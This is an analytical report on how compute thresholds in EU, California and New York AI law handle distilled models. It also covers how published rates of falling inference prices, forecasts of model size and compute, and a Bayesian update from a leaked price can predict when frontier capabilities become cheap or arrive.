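Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Better data and training methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If reasoning training cuts the compute needed to about a ninth, as in Epoch AI's GPT-4.5 illustration, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP to reach would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

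A fixed threshold therefore covers more models that are no longer exceptional as training budgets grow, and misses more dangerous models as methods improve. Raising it would exclude more of the unexceptional models but also miss more of the dangerous ones, and lowering it would do the reverse.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, adds that the laws don't count compute used to generate answers. A training-compute threshold wouldn't capture the o3 preview's gain on ARC-AGI-1 from more attempts with the same weights.

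Reasoning training counts toward the total but may barely change it (by about 1% for o1, by Ord's guess). Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a company modifying someone else's model becomes its legal provider in the EU only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company that gave another developer's model reasoning training equivalent to o1's would fall far below that threshold.

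These objections are much stronger against a threshold that alone decides which models a law covers than against one used as a first filter. The state laws are closer to the first kind, because they have no second test for a capable model below the threshold, such as o3.

### A distilled model below the line

When a model is distilled from another, whether it crosses a legal threshold can depend on which model's compute the law counts. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 300 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and exceeds every threshold. A year later, the developer trains a student with 50 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens, 5 trillion of which the older model generated. The student matches the older model in every test of dangerous capabilities.

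| What counts toward the student's total | FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 9.0 × 10²⁴ | no | no |
| The same, plus writing the 5 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | yes | no |
| The same, plus training the older model | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | yes | yes |

Under EU rules, the second row is the minimum. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the compute count includes synthetic data generation, pretraining and fine-tuning. The third row may apply too, because the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of the original model's life and mentions distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models. It is less clear whether this covers a student model with its own pretraining run.

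California and New York probably count only the compute in the first row. Their laws cover the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification of an existing model, but don't mention a teacher model or the text it generates. Curl warns that a developer could avoid SB 53 by distilling a large model into a small one, and suggests that California may have to count the teacher's compute.

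Counting the teacher's training compute would also be difficult, because a rival that bought the 5 trillion tokens through an API wouldn't know how much compute that was. Curl sees a similar difficulty with open-weight models. If the base model's compute counts, a company like Airbnb might qualify as a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. If it doesn't, firms selling near-frontier products built on open models could escape the law.

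The EU threshold has already missed a model that outscored GPT-4 on the ECI. Google trained Gemma 3 27B partly by distillation, with about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a quarter of the threshold. By the Act's standard, this isn't clearly a mistake. The systemic-risk class is for the most advanced models of the day, and GPT-4's level no longer qualified by 2025, so a developer releasing GPT-4 then could have tried to rebut the presumption that it belonged in the class. The omission is more troubling for anyone worried about a fixed level of danger, because a model that can help build a weapon is no less dangerous after a better one is released.

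### New York's abandoned rule

New York's law originally covered some distilled models. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of compute, and to models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. At the chip prices used above, the older model in the example costs about $120 million and its student about $10 million, so that version would have covered both.

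Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that removed the rule before it took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the legislature dropped both the distillation provision and the dollar thresholds. Hochul had objected that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Matching California simplified compliance but removed the only provision aimed directly at small models with frontier abilities.

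### Revenue, capability and a movable line

The $500 million revenue test doesn't close this gap. In all three states it applies in addition to the compute threshold, so a distilled model below 10²⁶ operations stays outside the law whatever its developer's revenue. The test also treats a heavily funded start-up with no revenue as a small developer. New York's original law would have covered such a company once it had spent more than $100 million on compute. Revenue is a sensible way to decide who can afford an audit, but it is a poor indicator of what a model can do.

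The EU's power to designate models by capability deals with the problem more directly. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and a designated developer has to wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. The criteria listed by the Future of Life Institute still begin with parameters, data and compute. Designation is also likely to come late because, under the Commission's guidelines, only compute triggers notification until the Commission adds benchmarks to the rules. A small model could therefore be on sale before officials have reason to look at it.

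Legislators can also let officials change the threshold. The Act's preamble, quoted by Mishcon de Reya, calls for adjusting the threshold over time and supplementing it with measures of capability, and the Commission can do both without a new act of Parliament. California's SB 53 gives officials less power. An earlier version would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, according to the California State Assembly, but the final law only requires recommendations to the legislature. Hooker favours thresholds that move with the distribution of current models. Such a threshold would stay near the frontier, but a developer couldn't be sure before training whether its model would exceed it.

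A better fix would keep compute as the trigger before training and add a capability test before release. Any developer that has already trained a frontier model would have to test its smaller models too, and report on those that match a covered model in a dangerous skill. This would cover the student model in the example without counting its teacher's compute, and it would not cover Airbnb. It would still miss a rival that had never trained a frontier model, so designation would be useful in that case.

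California has the next scheduled opportunity to consider such a change. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page gives 1 June 2026 as the deadline for public comments. The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect.

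## Forecasts made from price, size and compute

Legislators who set a training-compute threshold are partly making a forecast, because they assume that 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP will still pick out the most capable models some years later. A company whose agent costs too much wants to know when it will pay for itself, and a bank's security team wants to know how long most criminals will be unable to afford an attack that requires a Mythos-class model. Both need to know when an existing capability tier will become cheap, which several years of published prices can help predict. Predicting when a new tier will arrive is much harder, because developers keep most of the relevant figures secret.

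### How fast an existing ability gets cheaper

Published estimates of how fast inference prices fall range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year. The highest come from Epoch AI, which took leading models' scores on six benchmarks and tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that matched each score. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, fell 40-fold a year. For other scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold.

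Epoch's data shows how much these rates depend on short series. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, at three input tokens to one output token, and Microsoft's small Phi 4 beat GPT-4's science score for $0.12 in December 2024. Those two prices imply a 27-fold fall per year, while Epoch's line through all six record-low prices gives 40-fold. The 900-fold rate seems to come from the price of matching GPT-4o's science score, which fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in seven months. Epoch fitted a line to the four models in that series and expressed its slope as a yearly rate, but nobody observed a 900-fold fall. Epoch warns that the fastest falls were the most recent and may not last.

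Gundlach and colleagues find that prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, and give three reasons for the difference. They price a whole benchmark run, so a reasoning model with cheap tokens looks expensive if it uses many of them. Their data starts in April 2024, after the first rapid price cuts, and they have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Their rates also vary with the level of ability. The price of reaching the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7-fold.

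To separate the causes of the price decline, they use only open-weight models, which excludes most of the effect of shrinking profit margins, and then remove the fall in chip prices. They attribute the remaining decline, about threefold a year, to better models and software. A forecaster can extrapolate that part with more confidence than the rest, because a developer can give up its margin only once.

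A newer Epoch study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman counts tokens too. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of a fixed score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The main example, described in Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, is a score of 81% on GPQA Diamond. It cost $0.30 per question at the end of January 2025 and $0.0004 less than 18 months later, with GPT-5.6 Luna. (Pplware names the earlier model as o3, although OpenAI had released only o3-mini by then.)

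Part of that 725-fold fall probably came from OpenAI's decision to cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026. Epoch probably used the new price, because at the old one $0.0004 would have bought only 67 output tokens. If so, the fall would have been 145-fold a day earlier.

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls more slowly over time. Averaged over the five benchmarks, it falls by 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reaches the score, and by 32% a quarter (less than fivefold a year) two years later. If the rate drops evenly between the two, the cost falls about 37-fold in the first year and 9-fold in the second. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the early fall is faster because the first developer to reach a score can charge extra until rivals catch up, but they didn't test this. The 53-fold fall in eleven months on ARC-AGI-1, also for a new ability, roughly matches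 the early rate.

### Why a price index falls more slowly

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a far slower price decline by building a price index of the kind statisticians use for computers. The index combines 21,024 list prices with capability estimates based on each model's benchmark scores. At constant capability, the price per token fell by about 40% a year (1.7-fold, with an interval from 10% to 59%) from January 2025 to July 2026. An index that tracks the prices of existing models falls by only 7% a year, because developers seldom cut the price of an old model. Most of the savings come when a better model enters at a similar price.

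Those entries are irregular. Half of the total decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026. A smooth yearly rate can therefore be right on average but still be half a year off in predicting when the price a particular buyer is waiting for will arrive.

Zhu's index covers every model on sale, including those that are poor value, while Epoch follows a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that is good enough. This difference explains only part of the gap. When Zhu tracks just the lowest price among models above the January 2025 median in capability, that price falls 1.6-fold a year, and 2.3-fold for models above the 75th percentile. Both thresholds are fairly ordinary levels of ability, and the rates are close to the 1.7-fold that Gundlach and colleagues found for their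 lowest scores. Prices fall much faster for recently achieved abilities than for older ones.

The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, also estimated the change in cost per completed task. Zhu withdrew that estimate in November because Artificial Analysis had measured the models' token use only once, in summer 2026, and Zhu had applied those counts to every earlier month. The revised estimates are compatible with either a rise or a fall in cost per completed task. They cover only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch's lowest costs, so they don't contradict the 13-fold rate.

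Two other measures fall slowly because they don't hold ability constant. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. But economy models can now do far more than those from 2023, so buyers get more for the lower price. In data from the spending platform Ramp, the average price US businesses paid fell 41%, from a March peak of $1.15 per million tokens to $0.68 (Fortune, 2026). The share of usage going to frontier models also fell, from 53% in early August to 45% by September, so some of the saving came from choosing weaker models. OpenAI found the opposite shift among its business customers, but it counted only requests to its own models.

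### Testing the rates on Mythos

The price per million input tokens fell from $25 for Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 to $8 for Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, while the models improved. That is a 3.1-fold fall in 216 days, or about 7-fold a year. A buyer who needed only Mythos Preview's ability could have considered Opus 5.5, which is outside the Mythos line. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 performs like Fable 5.1 on much of the work. Fable 5.1 came two releases after Mythos Preview in the same line, so it was presumably at least as good apart from its safeguards. On that assumption, Opus 5.5 offered Mythos Preview's ability for $4 per million input tokens by 22 September.

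| Model taken to match Mythos Preview | Input price | Days later | Fall | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | $8 | 216 | 3.1-fold | 7-fold |
| Opus 5.5 | $4 | 168 | 6.3-fold | 54-fold |
| GPT-5.5, on AISI's simulated network attack only | $5 | 16 | 5-fold | 9-quadrillion-fold |

The last row uses the same arithmetic as the others, and its absurd result shows why a yearly rate based on a few weeks of prices is unreliable. Luna is a less extreme example. Latent Space notes that after its price cut, Luna at maximum effort matched the Artificial Analysis score of GPT-5.4, the flagship from March, at about a thirteenth of the price per token. Measured from GPT-5.4's release on 5 March, the yearly rate of price decline was about 10-fold on 29 July and 530-fold the next day, after the cut.

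It is more informative to ask what each published rate would have predicted for Mythos Preview's $25 after 168 days.

| Assumed rate of decline | Predicted input price on 22 September |
|---|---|
| Zhu, 40% a year | $19.80 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 5-fold to 10-fold a year | $8.70 to $11.90 |
| Epoch AI's average, 13-fold a year | $7.70 |
| Epoch AI for GPT-4's science score, 40-fold a year | $4.60 |
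| Epoch AI for a newly reached score, 66% a quarter | $3.40 |

The actual price of $4 lies between the last two figures, so Epoch's faster early rate looks like a better guide than any of the averages for an ability that has only just appeared. However, this is one case, and Epoch published that rate after the price had fallen.

The true decline may have been slower. The $25 may have included a premium for scarce chips, and Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on "much of the work" but not all of it. The table also applies rates for cost per task to prices per token, and the two can diverge in either direction. Opus 5.5 at maximum effort cost more per coding task than Fable 5.2 at high effort, even though its tokens were cheaper. By contrast, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol came close to Fable 5's score at about a third of the cost per task, while its input price was half of Fable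 5's and its output price was 60%.

In April, a security team could reasonably have assumed that the price of Mythos Preview's level of ability would fall about fivefold within six months. It could not reasonably have assumed another fivefold fall in the six months after that, because the price of an ability falls more slowly as the ability gets older.

### When open models catch up

Open-weight models limit how long a developer can charge a premium, because once an open model reaches a given level of capability, competition between its hosts pushes the price of that level towards cost. Gundlach and colleagues cite earlier research that estimates open models trail the best closed models by a few months to a year. At a growth rate of 14 points a year on the ECI, a three-month lag is a gap of 3.5 points and a one-year lag is a gap of 14.

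If the lag is still in that range, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview was due between the summer of 2026 and April 2027. It is hard to check whether one had arrived by November, because Epoch had published no official ECI score for Mythos Preview and the lag is for general capability. The lag could well be longer for memory of obscure facts, which depends on total parameters, and shorter for skills that developers can teach through distillation. With a range this wide, a security team would do best to plan for the shortest lag in it.

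The release of an open model matters more for misuse than a fall in price does. A developer can keep its classifiers in place when it lowers the price of a closed model, but it can't add them to an open model that other people already run.

### Why new abilities stay expensive

The newest abilities can get more expensive while older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running a benchmark on a frontier model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. If a run costs $100 today, the same score might cost $10 to $20 in a year, while a run on the new best model might cost $300 to $1,800. On GPQA Diamond, scores at a constant cost improved about half as fast as the record score, so roughly half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending.

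In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI accepts part of the reason for this: harder tasks often need more steps, and reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer reasoning well. Costs are therefore likely to be higher when a new ability first appears, but they don't rise with every release. In November the cost per task rose with Fable 5.2 but fell with GPT-6.2 Astra.

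High cost therefore often accompanies a new tier, but cost alone can't predict one. Forecasting when a new tier will arrive requires looking at what developers are likely to build, and the best-known forecasts of this kind predicted model size and compute.

### Erdil's forecasts of model size

In December 2024, Erdil estimated an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and he expected those models in the first half of 2025. He estimated about a 60% chance that frontier model sizes would grow less than tenfold over the three years after that.

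He expected models to grow again because demand was unlikely to rise as suddenly as it had after GPT-4, and because better chips favour larger models. He argued that, given the same large budget for reasoning, a small model may lose track of a long context or miss patterns that a larger one would notice. But he expected the growth to be limited because few customers would pay for the largest models. He estimated that existing hardware could serve a model with 100 trillion parameters at 10 to 20 tokens per second, for about $3,000 per million output tokens. A human would often cost no more than that, so he guessed that models of 1 to 10 trillion parameters with more reasoning would outcompete larger ones.

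Erdil's 80% forecast can't be checked against public information. OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its largest model, which counts in his favour, but the forecast was about most of a generation. His examples were GPT-5 and Claude 4, whose sizes are secret. Bojie Li's revised line for factual recall gives an estimate of about 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-5, the same as GPT-4's reported size, but this could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. The guess of 3 trillion for Claude Opus 4 is at least as uncertain.

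The missing figures make a large difference to Erdil's record. On the usual squared-error score, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible, an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Erdil also didn't define which models belonged to the next generation, so people might still disagree about the outcome even if all the figures were disclosed.

Erdil's 60% forecast runs until about the middle of 2028. If the new generation began near GPT-4's size, a tenfold increase would mean 18 trillion parameters. Li estimates that GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion, with an upper bound of 15.1 trillion, and outsiders usually guess 10 trillion for Mythos. Neither estimate is reliable, but both are below 18 trillion and in or near the range Erdil thought would win. His forecast therefore looks a little more likely to come true than when he made it.

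### Epoch's forecast of GPT-6's training compute

In September 2025 Epoch AI forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 had used less. It expected post-training to stay cheap to scale for not much more than a year. It also gave reasons the forecast might be wrong, including a shortage of good training text and of practice tasks for reinforcement learning.

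GPT-6 Astra came out a year later, but OpenAI has not published its training compute, so this forecast can't be firmly checked either. The indirect evidence favours Epoch's forecast. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year, which is a ninefold increase over the roughly two years between GPT-4.5's training run and Astra's. To spend no more on Astra's final run than on GPT-4.5's, OpenAI would have had to cut the final run's share of its compute spending to a ninth. Even then, newer chips would have done more arithmetic for the same money.

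Epoch was therefore probably right about the flagship. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol might well have used less compute than GPT-4.5. For either model, the comparison could depend on whether the total includes the compute of a larger teacher model, a problem Epoch raised when it made the forecast.

Even a confirmed forecast of compute would be weak evidence about capability. A forecaster in 2023 could have correctly predicted that OpenAI's next big training run would use ten times GPT-4's compute, as GPT-4.5 did, but would have been wrong to expect that model to lead the field.

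### Dating larger models from the chips that will run them

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, predicts when larger models will appear by looking at which chip systems developers will have. The guess of 10 trillion parameters for Mythos rests on the same kind of reasoning. Chip makers announce new systems well before delivering them, so forecasts made this way can extend a year or two ahead.

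A model runs efficiently when all its parameters fit in the memory of chips that exchange data at full speed, with room left for the key-value caches of many users. The table assumes that each parameter takes one byte and that parameters take up half the memory.

| System | Memory | Parameters that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 Nvidia H100s | 0.64 terabytes | 0.3 trillion |
| Amazon rack probably used for Claude Opus 4 | 6 terabytes | 3 trillion |
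| Nvidia rack with 72 Blackwell chips | about 14 terabytes | 7 trillion |
| Full pod of Google TPUv7 chips | about 1,770 terabytes | 885 trillion |

Splitting a model across several H100 servers makes each token more expensive. This could explain GPT-4.5's price and the short time it was available, if the model was too large for the servers that handled most of OpenAI's requests. If so, models of that size would have become practical to sell once racks with more memory were common, which is consistent with the appearance of Mythos Preview in 2026. The evidence is weaker because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published the size of its model.

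The next step is to estimate active parameters from the training system's computing power. Under the Chinchilla ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × N × 20N, where N is the number of active parameters, so N = √(compute/120). A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would train a model with about 2.9 trillion active parameters on about 58 trillion tokens. A developer that expects heavy use would choose fewer parameters and more text, and the best ratio is also different for a mixture-of-experts model. The forecast date allows time to install the chips, train the model and finish post-training.

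Memory barely limits model size on the newest systems. A TPUv7 pod could hold a model far larger than anyone is likely to train, so compute, training data and customers' budgets now matter more. The method estimates the largest model a developer could sensibly run, which may be much larger than the one it builds.

Growth in raw computing power also understates how quickly these systems improve. Epoch AI finds that the capacity to serve agents, which depends on memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. A forecast based only on arithmetic capacity would therefore predict that large models become affordable later than they actually will.

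### Forecasts from capability trends and revenue

Extending a capability trend doesn't require guessing a model's size. Adding 14 points a year to the December 2025 ECI record of 155.1 would have predicted 162.0 for 9 June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. This was an easy test, because Epoch fitted that slope partly to scores from the same months, but no forecast from size or price has come nearly as close.

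Forecasts that extend a trend fail when the rate changes. A forecast made in June 2024 using the older rate of 8 points a year would have put the record two years later at about 146, more than 16 points too low. An April 2026 study, summarised on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and attributed it to reasoning models. Model size probably did not signal this acceleration in advance.

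METR's time horizons are easier to interpret than index points but now harder to check. From 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every 4.2 months gives 53 hours by November, and doubling every three months gives 96. METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours, so it couldn't distinguish between these two forecasts with its current tasks.

A model may also score highly before it is as useful as people expect. In November, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the ECI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee.

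The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, also looks at revenue. Customers have little reason to keep paying for a model that is good only at benchmarks, so growing sales are evidence of useful ability. But revenue equals price times use, and because prices are falling, revenue growth alone understates the growth in use. If a company's revenue doubles while its average price per token falls by 41%, the fall in Ramp's data, its customers are using 3.4 times as many tokens.

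Revenue mostly reflects models that are already on sale. Anthropic's annualised sales more than doubled in the first two months of 2026, before any customer could buy Mythos Preview, so that growth was not a direct sign that the model was coming. The sales did help pay for later compute and infrastructure, on which Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A forecaster can use revenue to judge whether a developer can afford the next large training run, but should still allow for a disappointing result.

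### What a leaked price should add

Suppose a leaked draft lists an unreleased model at five times the price of its developer's best current one. A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much this should change a forecast that already follows the ECI trend, after choosing three probabilities. The probabilities below are illustrative.

Before the leak, the forecaster gives a 15% chance that the developer's next model will be a jump, meaning here that it scores 5 points above the trend. If a jump is coming, a price this high has a 30% chance. If not, it still has a 10% chance, because developers also charge a lot for models that are merely large or when chips are scarce. The updated probability of a jump is

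(0.15 × 0.30) ÷ (0.15 × 0.30 + 0.85 × 0.10) = 0.35

The chance of a jump has more than doubled but is still below 50%. A jump is worth 5 index points, so the 20-percentage-point rise in its probability raises the expected score by about 1 point, which is less than the trend gains in a month.

If the draft also describes the model as larger than its predecessor, this adds little, because expensive models are usually large. If 90% of expensive jumps and 80% of other expensive models are larger, the probability of a jump rises only from 35% to 37%. Treating size as independent evidence would count much of the same information twice.

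A leaked test result should count for much more. If a strong result on an unfamiliar benchmark appears for 70% of models that are a jump in capability and 10% of other models, it raises the probability of a jump from 35% to 79%.

The estimate depends heavily on how often ordinary models have high prices. If a chip shortage makes 20% of ordinary models expensive, instead of 10%, the leaked price raises the chance of a jump only from 15% to 21%. Past cases don't settle how reliably a high price signals a jump. OpenAI charged six times GPT-4o's price for o1-preview, which was a jump, and far more for GPT-4.5, which was not. Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's trend but probably close to the industry's, so a forecaster also has to decide in advance which trend a model must beat to count as a jump.

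An ordinary price is even weaker evidence. If 70% of jumps and 90% of other models have ordinary prices, seeing one lowers the chance of a jump from 15% to 12%. Many large gains have come at ordinary prices, and a forecaster who took an ordinary price as a sign that no jump was coming would have missed GPT-6.1 Sol.

A leak can change the expected release date much more than the expected score. A developer that has drafted an announcement probably has a working model, which its staff may already be using. A forecaster who saw a 20% chance of a new Anthropic tier within three months could reasonably have raised it to 80% after reading the leaked Capybara draft in March 2026, without knowing the model's price or parameter count. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.
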